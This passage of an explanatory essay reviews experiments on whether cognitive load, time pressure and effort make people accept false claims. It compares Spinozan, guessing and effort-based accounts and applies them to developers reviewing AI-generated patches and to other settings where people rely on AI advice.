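The errors in the mostly-true group look Spinozan, because people called false claims true about twice as often as they called true claims false. The mostly-false group showed the opposite imbalance. Yet people remembered green and red badges about equally well in both groups. Nadarevic and Bell found no reliable difference (p = .32), and their sample was large enough for a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 0.15. The groups differed mainly in how people guessed.

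The result also counts against Gilbert's comparison of memory to a library that tags only its fiction, so that confirmed and unchecked claims look the same. Participants remembered green badges about twice as often as they remembered that a claim had carried no badge. When Nadarevic and Bell altered the model so that only false claims had a tag, it fitted the answers very badly. They also tested the idea that people tag whatever surprises them. Participants were better at recognising claims with the rarer badge, but not reliably better at remembering which badge a claim had carried.

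A Spinozan could reply that remembering a green badge is not the same as believing a claim, since a person might believe everything she reads and still recall which claims had the badge. The model also counts any "true" answer that does not come from a remembered badge as a guess, so if people took untagged claims to be true, as the Spinozan model says, their answers would be counted as guesses. However, a built-in default should favour "true" in both groups, and people who had seen mostly red badges guessed "green" only about a quarter of the time. The Spinozan can still say that these people had enough attention to correct their first impressions, since Nadarevic and Bell did not distract anyone.

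### Interruptions from a mother and a little brother

Nadarevic had already studied distraction with Edgar Erdfelder, in two experiments that the psychologist Lisa Fazio describes in the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?*. In the first, 65 students prepared for an imaginary quiz show. They read obscure trivia, such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain", and after each statement saw the word "true", "false" or "uncertain". While the word was on the screen, about half of the students also saw a picture of a woman or a boy, representing an interruption by their mother or little brother, and had to press the matching key. These students remembered both "true" and "false" labels less well than the others did. The Cartesian model predicts this result, which held whether or not the researchers corrected for guessing.

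In the second experiment, 86 students learned Hopi sentences like Gilbert's, with pictures of ringing phones as the interruptions. Their uncorrected answers resembled Gilbert's results, with interrupted students doing worse than the others on false sentences but equally well on true ones. According to the multinomial model, however, interruption had impaired memory only for the "true" labels and had made students more likely to guess "true" when they did not remember.

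People can forget more "true" labels and still give as many correct answers about true sentences if they guess "true" more often. Suppose they remember 50% of these labels and guess "true" for 40% of the rest. They are right 50% + 20% = 70% of the time. If an interruption lowers memory to 40% but leads them to guess "true" for 50% of the rest, they are right 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. For false sentences, the extra guesses of "true" are all mistakes, so an experimenter who compares only correct answers will think that load has damaged memory for falsehoods.

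Neither the Spinozan nor the Cartesian model predicts that load should harm memory only for "true" labels. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people tag a claim as true or false when the tag is useful. Someone learning a language benefits from knowing that "monishna" means "star", but gains almost nothing from knowing that it doesn't. In a quiz, it also helps to know which answers are wrong. The experiment does not show that rejecting a claim is effortless, because even uninterrupted students remembered the "false" labels in the Hopi task less well than the "true" ones, which left less memory for an interruption to impair.

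In both experiments, interrupted students guessed "true" for a larger share of the labels they had forgotten. The guessing account predicts that load makes people guess more often, but it gives no obvious reason why load should change what they guess. Perhaps interrupted students had noticed less about the mix of labels and fell back on everyday expectations. A Spinozan would say that interruption had left more of their first beliefs uncorrected. The model cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

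### False claims that are easy to reject

Whether rejecting a claim takes extra effort also depends on what a person learns when the claim turns out to be false. Hasson and colleagues, whose work the Psychonomic Society article also covers, found Gilbert's pattern only with claims that tell a reader little if they are false. If it is false that someone walks to work barefoot, they may wear any kind of shoe or take the bus. But if it is false that Amy is liberal, a reader can conclude that Amy is conservative and remember that instead. The reader then has no "false" tag to lose, much like the children who heard that modis are mean.

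The developer sees both kinds of claim. If she learns that the note "This change leaves the login check in place" is false, she knows that the patch removed or altered the check. If the tool's claim "The slowdown comes from the image cache" is false, the cause could be anywhere else in the program. Hasson's evidence suggests she is more likely to go back to believing the claim about the cache.

Richter and colleagues found Gilbert's pattern with statements that people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not with statements that people could quickly recognise as false even when distracted, such as "soft soap is edible". They concluded that strong background knowledge lets people check a claim quickly and with little effort as they take it in.

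Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook more false claims for true than true claims for false when the claims were plausible, and the reverse when they were implausible. If people believed every claim they understood and sometimes failed to correct themselves, they might accept fewer false claims when the claims were implausible, but it is hard to see why they would mistake more true claims for false than false claims for true. The guessing account explains this pattern, because someone who has forgotten whether a claim was labelled true or false can guess from how likely it sounds.

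A developer who wrote the login code can probably dismiss an AI tool's wrong note about it even when she is tired or distracted. She is more likely to be misled when the tool makes a plausible claim about a part of the program she has never opened.

### Swayed without any distraction

Most of these experiments used short, unconnected statements. Pantazi and colleagues suspected that false details are harder to discount when they are part of a story, and ran four experiments with crime reports based on those Gilbert's team had used.

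In the first, 74 students listened to one report with damning false details and one with mitigating ones. As in the later study with professional judges, they knew which of two voices to disregard. To distract them, half were also told to count how often they heard forms of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false details shifted judgements of the criminals by 0.48 standard deviations among the distracted students and 0.57 among the others. Distraction made memory worse for true, false and new statements alike.

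The second experiment followed Gilbert's method more closely. Forty-three students read the reports aloud from a screen, with true statements in green and false ones in red, and about half of them also had to look for the digit 5. The false details shifted judgements by 1.35 standard deviations with the digit task and 1.00 without it, but the difference was not reliable. This is weaker evidence that load does not matter, because the distracted students responded correctly to only 18% of the digit displays. Pressing one of the two keys at random would have been correct about 50% of the time, so they must have left many displays unanswered, and they may have given most of their attention to the reports.

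True statements outnumbered false ones in both experiments, which might have taught the students to guess "true". Pantazi and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with equal numbers of each and no distraction. The false details still shifted the judgements of 43 students by 0.42 standard deviations, and the students mistook false statements for true more often than true ones for false.

In the fourth experiment, another 43 students read a short summary of each crime and then a list of further statements, one at a time, each with "true" or "false" below it. Every statement was true for some students and false for others. Overall, students no longer confused more false statements than true ones. A small bias remained for some statements, about half the size of the one in the third experiment. A label may be easier to remember when it belongs to a single statement, or a story may make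 its details seem truer because they fit together. An AI agent's account of a day's work is more like the crime reports than this list.

These results are a problem for the Spinozan model because load was supposed to explain when people fail to reject what they first believed. The undistracted students had their full attention and had been warned in advance which voice to ignore, and the false details swayed them anyway. Porot and Mandelbaum can answer that people are mentally lazy and often do not reject claims even when they could. That saves the model, but if people with attention to spare also fail to correct themselves, the effect of load can no longer be the main evidence that they believed the claim in the first place.

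The guessing account does not explain the results much better. It explains how people answer when they must call a claim true or false, but the students who judged the criminals did not have to do that. In the first and third experiments, when students mistook a new statement for one they had heard, they called it false more often than true, so they were not simply guessing "true" whenever they were unsure. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that familiarity, which makes old statements seem truer, also makes new ones seem false by contrast. A defender could say that familiarity also informs guesses, but the account would then no longer depend on how often claims of that kind are true.

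Pantazi and colleagues think that people mostly go wrong after they have understood a claim. They remember the detail but no longer connect it with the knowledge that it was false. They may also use the detail in a judgement and neglect what they know about its source. In an earlier study that Pantazi and colleagues describe, people who had answered questions about whether someone was aggressive later tended to rate that person as aggressive, even if they had answered no. On this view, a person can reject a claim as she reads it and still rely on it later.

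People therefore often lean towards judging claims true, with or without load, although those who expect lies can lean the other way. Researchers still dispute whether rejecting a claim takes more effort than accepting it. Gilbert's pattern shows up mainly when a claim is plausible, the reader knows little about the subject and she would learn nothing from finding out that the claim was false. Even then, the pattern may come from guessing. A lighter workload would help the developer notice a wrong detail in an agent's report, but it may not stop her from building on that detail a week later.

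## The view that accepting saves more effort than checking is worth

A developer may approve an AI-written patch unread because she expects checking it to take more effort than it would save. She may do this without believing that the patch works or guessing that it does. On the effort account, acceptance is a choice about how to use time and attention, and an overloaded reviewer accepts more because she has less of both to spare.

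Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong and L the loss to the reviewer if she accepts a wrong claim. If she accepts without checking, she can expect to lose p × L. A check costs her c and finds an error, if there is one, with probability q. If she checks, she can therefore expect to lose c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking leaves her better off when

c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

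p × q × L > c.

Suppose 5% of the tool's patches are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and an error that slips through will take the developer an hour to clean up next week. A check then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes. If it takes longer than that, she saves time in the long run by approving patches unread. But the company may count 1,000 minutes lost to the same error, including the time of colleagues who have to trace the fault and customers who cannot log in. To the company, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 minutes. It would therefore want her to make a ten-minute check, even though she would lose more than eight minutes on average by doing so.

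Load makes each minute of her time more valuable. On a quiet day, a check that takes a minute and a half is barely worth making. If a colleague is waiting and her own work is due, a minute today may matter as much to her as two minutes next week. The same check then takes the equivalent of three minutes, so she skips it. Load can also make the check less effective. If distraction lowers q from 0.6 to 0.4, the check is worth only 1.2 minutes, which is less than the time it takes even on a quiet day.

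### What a rejection costs after the check

A reviewer who finds an error has to explain the problem, perhaps argue about it, and wait for a new version while other people wait for her. Sometimes she has to redo the work herself. If all this takes time r, catching an error saves her only L − r, and a check is worth making when p × q × (L − r) > c. With r at 40 minutes, the developer's check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. If r is larger than L, even an instant, effortless check is worth nothing to her, because she would approve the patch whatever she found.

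False alarms make this worse. Suppose her checks also lead her to reject one sound patch in ten. Out of 100 patches, she will send back three bad ones and nine or ten sound ones, and she has to explain each rejection. An AI tool may rewrite a rejected patch within a minute, but then she has another patch to review.

Approval often takes one click. GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, lets programs submit reviews on a person's behalf, and it requires a written comment with a request for changes but not with an approval. The British Home Office uses an algorithm that recommends what to do next in immigration cases. The campaign group Privacy International says that officials there likewise have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Computer Weekly reports that the group has complained about such "design nudges" to the data-protection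 regulator, the ICO. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the Home Office says that staff can accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for either. Both descriptions can be true, since an official with no target still saves a few minutes by accepting. Neither shows how often officials accept recommendations that they should have rejected.

### Mazes, highlighted paths and a fifty-cent reward

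*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the effort account in five experiments with 731 people. Earlier studies had mostly found that people accept as many wrong AI answers with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the explanations in those studies took about as much work as doing the task, so people had no reason to read them.

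They chose a task that let them vary both amounts of work. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a path highlighted on the maze or the same path in words ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Small mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and large ones 50. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

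| Comparison | People | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of small mazes, no explanation | 85 | Higher |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, small and medium mazes | 170 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, large mazes | 170 | Lower |
| Written path instead of highlighted path, medium mazes | 170 | Higher |
| Written path instead of highlighted path, large mazes | 170 | Higher |
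| Highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall, instead of a plain one, large mazes | 100 | Lower (0%) |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer, large mazes | 114 | Lower |

Some people appear in more than one row. The highlighted path helped on the mazes that took the most work to solve alone, as the effort account predicts, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too. The written path did no better than no explanation, presumably because following dozens of written turns is nearly as much work as solving the maze alone. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions.

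Most of these results have a simpler explanation, which the experiments can't rule out because they recorded whether people agreed with the AI system, not whether they checked its suggestion. On a large maze, some people may have tried to find the way and failed. When a path turns blue at a wall, people can see the error without weighing whether a check is worth the effort. A change in difficulty may therefore have altered q in the checking rule, the chance that a check succeeds, as well as people's willingness to check.

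The experiment with rewards is better evidence that people choose whether to check, since an extra 49 cents changes neither the maze nor the explanation. Each person worked at both rates and accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher one. But the experiment also suggests that paying more is a weak way to reduce these errors. In the researchers' statistical models, adding a highlighted path had more than twice the estimated effect of multiplying the reward by fifty.

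In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to estimate how much pay each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. They gave up more pay for explanations that saved them more work, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward. However, this does not show that they did so whenever they accepted a wrong suggestion.

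A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because finding a path takes a long time but anyone can quickly see whether a drawn path crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that few do. For the developer, a test that fails when she runs it is as easy to check as the highlighted path. A paragraph on why the AI tool chose its approach usually is not, because she would have to read the code to find out whether the paragraph is true.

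Later work on written answers supports this limit. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation accepted more AI answers, and missed more errors, than people who had only the source document. The researchers suggest that participants took the easy answer when checking was hard. But they also suspect that participants sometimes leaned towards rejecting an answer when they had too little information to check it fully, so people do not always accept unchecked claims. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a wider set of experiments and finds that features that make checking easier, such as sources, have the more reliable effects. It also finds that researchers usually measure whether people relied on an answer but often not whether they doubted or checked it, a weakness that many of these studies share with the maze experiments.

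### Paying people to work out their own answers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI answer or work out her own. She does best to accept when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

P_AI and P_H are the probabilities that the AI's answer and her own would be right, λ is the effort of working out her own answer, γ is the reward for a right answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If λ is a tenth of γ + β, the total difference between being right and being wrong, she should accept an AI answer that is up to ten percentage points less likely to be right than hers. She would then be overrelying on the AI system while knowing exactly how good it is.

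The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to label 30 distorted pictures, so spending longer on one picture left less time for the others. One group earned 6 pence for every correct label. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to work out the label themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for working out a label when the AI system had low confidence in its own.

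| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct labels | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to work out a label, then gave the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Bonuses strongly affected how often people accepted AI labels, as the effort account predicts, but barely changed accuracy. Some participants said they worked out labels they already agreed with because they wanted the bonus. The bonuses also discouraged people from accepting AI labels on pictures where the AI system was better than they were. The selective bonus did raise accuracy where people were better than the AI system, from about 50% to 57%. But people who received it reported a higher cognitive load than those with no bonus and finished fewer pictures (23.6 against 25.4). The simple rule omits the effort of deciding which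 claims are worth checking.

### How a better AI system can lead to worse work

Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole job. The worker in their model can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the AI system and accept whatever comes back. If she finds an error, she redoes the task, and her own attempt may fail. Her net gain from checking is

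(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s).

Here p_a is the chance that the AI system is right, and φ(s) is the chance that a check with effort s finds an error. The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. Her own attempt succeeds with probability p_w and costs C_w, and the check costs C_v(s). The formula is the checking rule with the cost of redoing the work included. In it, 1 − p_a corresponds to p, φ(s) to q, the part in square brackets to L − r, and C_v(s) to c.

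The worker chooses what is best for her, but the institution that employs her has more at stake. In the researchers' illustration, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs them 6 and 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own. Suppose doing the task costs her 1 in effort, of which the institution bears 0.3. The average payoffs are then:

| | Worker | Institution |
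|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Accepts unchecked work from an AI system that is right 65% of the time | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Accepts unchecked work from an AI system that is right 70% of the time | 3.8 | 6.2 |

If the AI system is right 65% of the time, the worker does the task herself. If it improves to 70%, she does better by accepting its work, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Checking could prevent this loss, but only if she is good at it. If her most thorough check finds one error in six, it raises her payoff by about 0.5, but the effort lowers it by 1. A worker who was better at finding errors would check, and the institution could then benefit from the better system.

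The change is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best to delegate all or none. When Huang and colleagues subtracted from that payoff an amount that grows faster as she delegates more, some workers delegated only part of their tasks, but the institution could still lose.

Their version with limited time comes closest to overload. A tight limit leaves no time either to do the task or to check the AI's work carefully, so some workers who would otherwise have done the task themselves accept AI work unchecked. They do this without becoming more gullible or misjudging anything, so a company could train its developers to be sceptical and still get the same result if it left them the same number of patches and the same hours.

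*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related result from an earlier model, in which workers stop trying to find things out because the AI system usually decides anyway. An employer may then do better to leave decisions with people, or even to avoid making the AI system more reliable. But AI assistance does not always save effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) summarises another model in which assistance improves overall accuracy but can increase some errors and make people think harder.

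All this is theory, and there is little evidence for the delegation model. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to records of clinicians who diagnosed cases with and without an AI system. Working alone, one clinician agreed with the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI system, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The system's own output matched the experts in 14. By fitting the model, they estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the system's errors, but this figure depends on a difference of one case. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

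### Misjudging the chance of an error

The developer cannot look up p and q when she opens a patch, so she has to estimate them. If she thinks 1% of the tool's patches are wrong when the true figure is 5%, a check seems worth about 22 seconds to her instead of 1.8 minutes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know.

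An AI system's writing style can also affect her estimate without giving her any evidence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. Fluent prose may mislead people in the same way, since a language model can write a false note about a login check as smoothly as a true one.

People also misjudge their checks. In the same experiment, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some verified the chatbot's information by asking the chatbot again. A system that was wrong the first time may well repeat the mistake, so q is low even though the person feels she has checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also describes a study of 22 professional analysts who reviewed AI-generated data analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and when something looked off, they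 turned to whether the results made sense. This saves effort, but it fails when a wrong analysis looks normal.

Defenders of the effort account can reply that it does not require people's estimates to be accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously, in which case their choices depend on their estimates of p, q, L and c. A reviewer who skips a check because she underestimates p is still saving effort, but she is acting on bad information. Correcting her estimates would not always help. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that AI advice can lead to worse decisions even for someone who balances accuracy against effort perfectly.

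This reply makes the account harder to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any decision afterwards by choosing suitable estimates. But the account still predicts that if the claims stay the same and an error would hurt the reviewer more, she will check more. The people in the mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when 50 cents was at stake. Experiments with faulty AI answers point the same way, though in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) money made people more accurate but did not fully restore their willingness to admit they didn't know.

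The effort account has more trouble explaining the crime-report studies by Gilbert's and Pantazi's teams, because the false details swayed people who had nothing to check. A defender could say that disregarding a vivid detail also takes effort, but that would bring the account close to the Spinozan model. Both accounts can also be right about the same reviewer. The effort of checking may determine whether the developer opens the code, and if she doesn't, the note she has read shapes what she thinks.

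Making rejection easier than approval would help separate the effort account from the Spinozan model. Suppose a review tool required a written reason for every approval but let the developer reject a patch with one click, and that sending back a sound patch caused her little trouble. On the effort account, she should start rejecting patches she has not read. On the Spinozan model, she might reject just as many, but if someone later asked her what a patch did, she would still tend to repeat the claims in the tool's note.

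## Whether load and time pressure make people accept wrong AI answers

A computer told Gilbert's participants which statements were false, but the developer has to search the code to discover that the tool's note about the login check is wrong. Overload can interfere with finding the error or with remembering it afterward, and Gilbert tested only the second. Experiments that give people a mix of right and wrong AI answers mostly test whether they notice the errors, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

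An overloaded developer who never opens the code has no grounds for rejecting the note, so all three explanations are consistent with her accepting it. Their predictions differ more clearly when other conditions change.

| | Load rises | She may answer "unsure" | She learns that the AI system is less reliable | Accuracy earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinozan model | She accepts more wrong claims, and as many right ones as before | Little change | Little change while she is overloaded | Helps only if she has attention left for rejecting |
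| Guessing account | She is undecided more often and mostly guesses "true" | "Unsure" replaces many acceptances | Her guesses move towards "false" | Little change, unless she can look again or answer "unsure" |
| Effort account | She checks less and accepts more claims of both kinds | She uses it if it costs her less than checking | She checks more | She checks more and accepts fewer wrong claims |

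An experiment can properly test the predictions about load only if it includes correct AI answers as well as wrong ones. A loss of sensitivity makes people reject more correct answers, while a shift towards acceptance makes them reject fewer. Many experiments on AI advice report only how people responded to the wrong answers.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. For each puzzle, people could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call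 adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they opened it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77 against 65 out of 100), and those who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

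The second experiment added time pressure. Of 485 people, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle the limit reduced correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the limit did not consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% without the limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72.3% against 74.6%). They followed its correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%).

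The next table shows sensitivity and criterion calculated from these rates and from the rates in a third experiment, in which some people received rewards and feedback. As before, a hit means rejecting a wrong answer.

| | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
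| No reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Reward and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Even with unlimited time, people who consulted the chatbot could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The time limit may have removed what little sensitivity they had, though that change is not statistically reliable (p = .10). The criterion, c, did not move towards acceptance. If anything, it moved towards rejection, but this could be an artefact of how Shaw and Nave scored puzzles that ran out of time. They counted these as wrong answers, and if they also counted them as rejections of the chatbot's advice, the limit would appear to have made people more sceptical. If one consultation in ten ended that way, c among the people who did answer would be about 0.76, the same as without a limit.

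Accounts of this experiment disagree about whether time pressure made people rely more on the chatbot. Dolan (2026) writes in the news article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* that reliance "remained strong" under the time limit, which does not imply an increase. But Shaw and Nave state that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19. Their paper includes both statements because they rest on different comparisons.

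The odds ratio comes from a pooled analysis of the three experiments, limited to cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. It compares people who followed that answer with only those who rejected it and solved the puzzle. Under time pressure, the share who rejected the answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The share who followed the wrong answer rose from about 76% to about 80%. The odds ratio is therefore large mainly because successful corrections became rare, and its confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. The 30-second limit made the few people who doubted the advice much less likely to find the right answer, but it did not measurably make people more willing to take wrong advice.

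The time limit also lowered accuracy about as much without the chatbot as with it. In the pooled data, accuracy fell by 13.5 points when people worked alone, by 13.5 when the chatbot was right and by 11.3 when it was wrong. If time pressure mainly made people defer to the chatbot, we would expect accuracy to fall most when the chatbot was wrong.

In the third experiment, 450 people worked without a time limit. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers twice as often as the others did and accepted slightly more of its correct ones, but still followed 58% of the wrong answers. If they had simply become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its correct answers too, so they had probably begun to check. This supports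 the effort account, but the feedback also taught people that the chatbot was often wrong. Because the same group received both money and feedback, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money.

### Aliens, hotel reviews and faces

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reported two earlier experiments, and time pressure increased overreliance in only one of them. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, such as that an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquillisers. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

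In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers on the screen. When the AI system's recommendation was wrong or inferior, people who saw it at the outset gave the same answer 51% of the time without a timer and 56% of the time with one, a difference that was not significant (p = .13). But people who had worked one timed shift kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden some of the effect. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Overreliance on recommendations shown at the outset was significantly higher under time pressure (p = .008).

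The finding supports the effort account, but it does not show a shift in criterion, because Swaroop and colleagues did not separately analyse how often people accepted the best recommendations. Their measure of overreliance also counts accepting inferior medicines. Someone who checks that a recommended medicine would work, but does not search for a better one, has verified the claim and made a sensible choice about her time. A developer does the same when she approves a working but inelegant patch.

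Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the stakes as well as the time limit. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person gave an answer, saw the judgement of an AI system that was right half the time, and then answered again. For some reviews, a correct final answer earned 50 cents. For others, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, or people had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

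Haduong and Smith measured how often correct advice led people to fix a wrong answer, and how often people kept a right answer despite wrong advice. If a deadline simply made people more accepting, the first rate should rise and the second should fall. But when the AI system explained its advice, both rates fell under the deadline, which suggests people became less sensitive to whether the advice was right. Without an explanation, the first rate barely changed and the second fell, so there may also have been some shift towards acceptance. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." If most people had done that, they would also have accepted more of the correct advice. These findings are tentative, because pressure reliably predicted only overall accuracy in the regression models.

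The threat of losing 80 cents made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but they did little better. People usually identify fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, so looking harder does not help much. In the checking rule from the effort account (p × q × L > c), the penalty raised L, the loss from accepting a wrong claim, but q, the chance that a check finds the error, stayed close to zero. Bigger penalties for missed bugs would likewise do little to help a developer who does not understand the code she is reviewing.

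Relying more on AI under time pressure can also be the right response. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds.

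Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and makes her mistakes independently of the system's. When they disagree, the system is right in

(0.923 × 0.20) / (0.923 × 0.20 + 0.077 × 0.80) ≈ 75%

of cases. If a short glimpse reduces her own accuracy to 70%, the figure rises to 84%. She should therefore give way more often, and she will let through more of the system's errors when she does. An experimenter who looked only at those errors would conclude that haste had made her gullible.

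Hua and colleagues also found that people were less accurate when the system was wrong, whatever the viewing time. But the system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so each person's results provide little evidence about whether shorter viewing made people more likely to accept those errors. An earlier preregistered experiment by the same team found no significant effects, perhaps because people did so well alone that they had little to gain from help. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), a thesis that tested 56 people, also found no significant overall effect of time pressure on performance with a face-recognition aid, though participants did worse on pairs showing different people when they had less time.

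### Experts and programmers in a hurry

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's figures on the screen. Each time, they worked under time pressure for half of the images. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

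With percentages, a person can accept part of a claim. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice,

(F − I) / (A − I),

where I is her initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final estimate. An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI system suggest 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the experts gave the AI figure almost as much weight as their own, and more under time pressure. This explains how errors could grow without becoming more frequent, because the same wrong figure pulled the experts further. More experienced experts relied on the system less.

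Giving all advice more weight looks more like a shift in criterion than a loss of sensitivity. But the experts' unaided estimates were also worse under time pressure, so some of the added weight may have been justified, as it was for the people matching faces. AI support reduced the harm time pressure did to the experts' overall performance.

The study closest to the developer's job gave people much more time. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) had 40 freelance programmers build small web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. Software recorded their screens and keystrokes. A language model then divided each recording into steps and estimated how many steps the person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps recorded and m is the estimated number without AI. A programmer who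 took 30 steps on a task estimated to take 50 without AI scores 0.4.

The programmers with one hour scored 0.451 on average, and those with four hours scored 0.308 (p = .018). Those with one hour used AI output directly in 25.6% of the classified interactions and rejected it in 15.6%. Those with four hours used it directly in 11.9% and rejected it in 22.8%. The one-hour group did not report a higher cognitive load, perhaps because handing work to the tool had kept it down.

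These results agree with the effort account, but they are weak evidence that time pressure causes overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues built the study to test their score, so they assumed that time pressure increases reliance and treated the difference between the groups as evidence that the score works. More conventional measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI, did not differ significantly. The score also does not measure whether the AI output was right. The hurried programmers may have stopped rejecting bad code or stopped rewriting good code to suit their own taste, so the study cannot separate sensitivity from criterion.

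*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026) found no effect of time pressure on how often people took advice from ChatGPT or another person in a game about trusting others with money. However, the time constraints always came in the second half, so practice at the game could have offset their effect. The advice in such a game is also neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether time pressure makes people accept wrong answers.

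### Deadlines without AI advice

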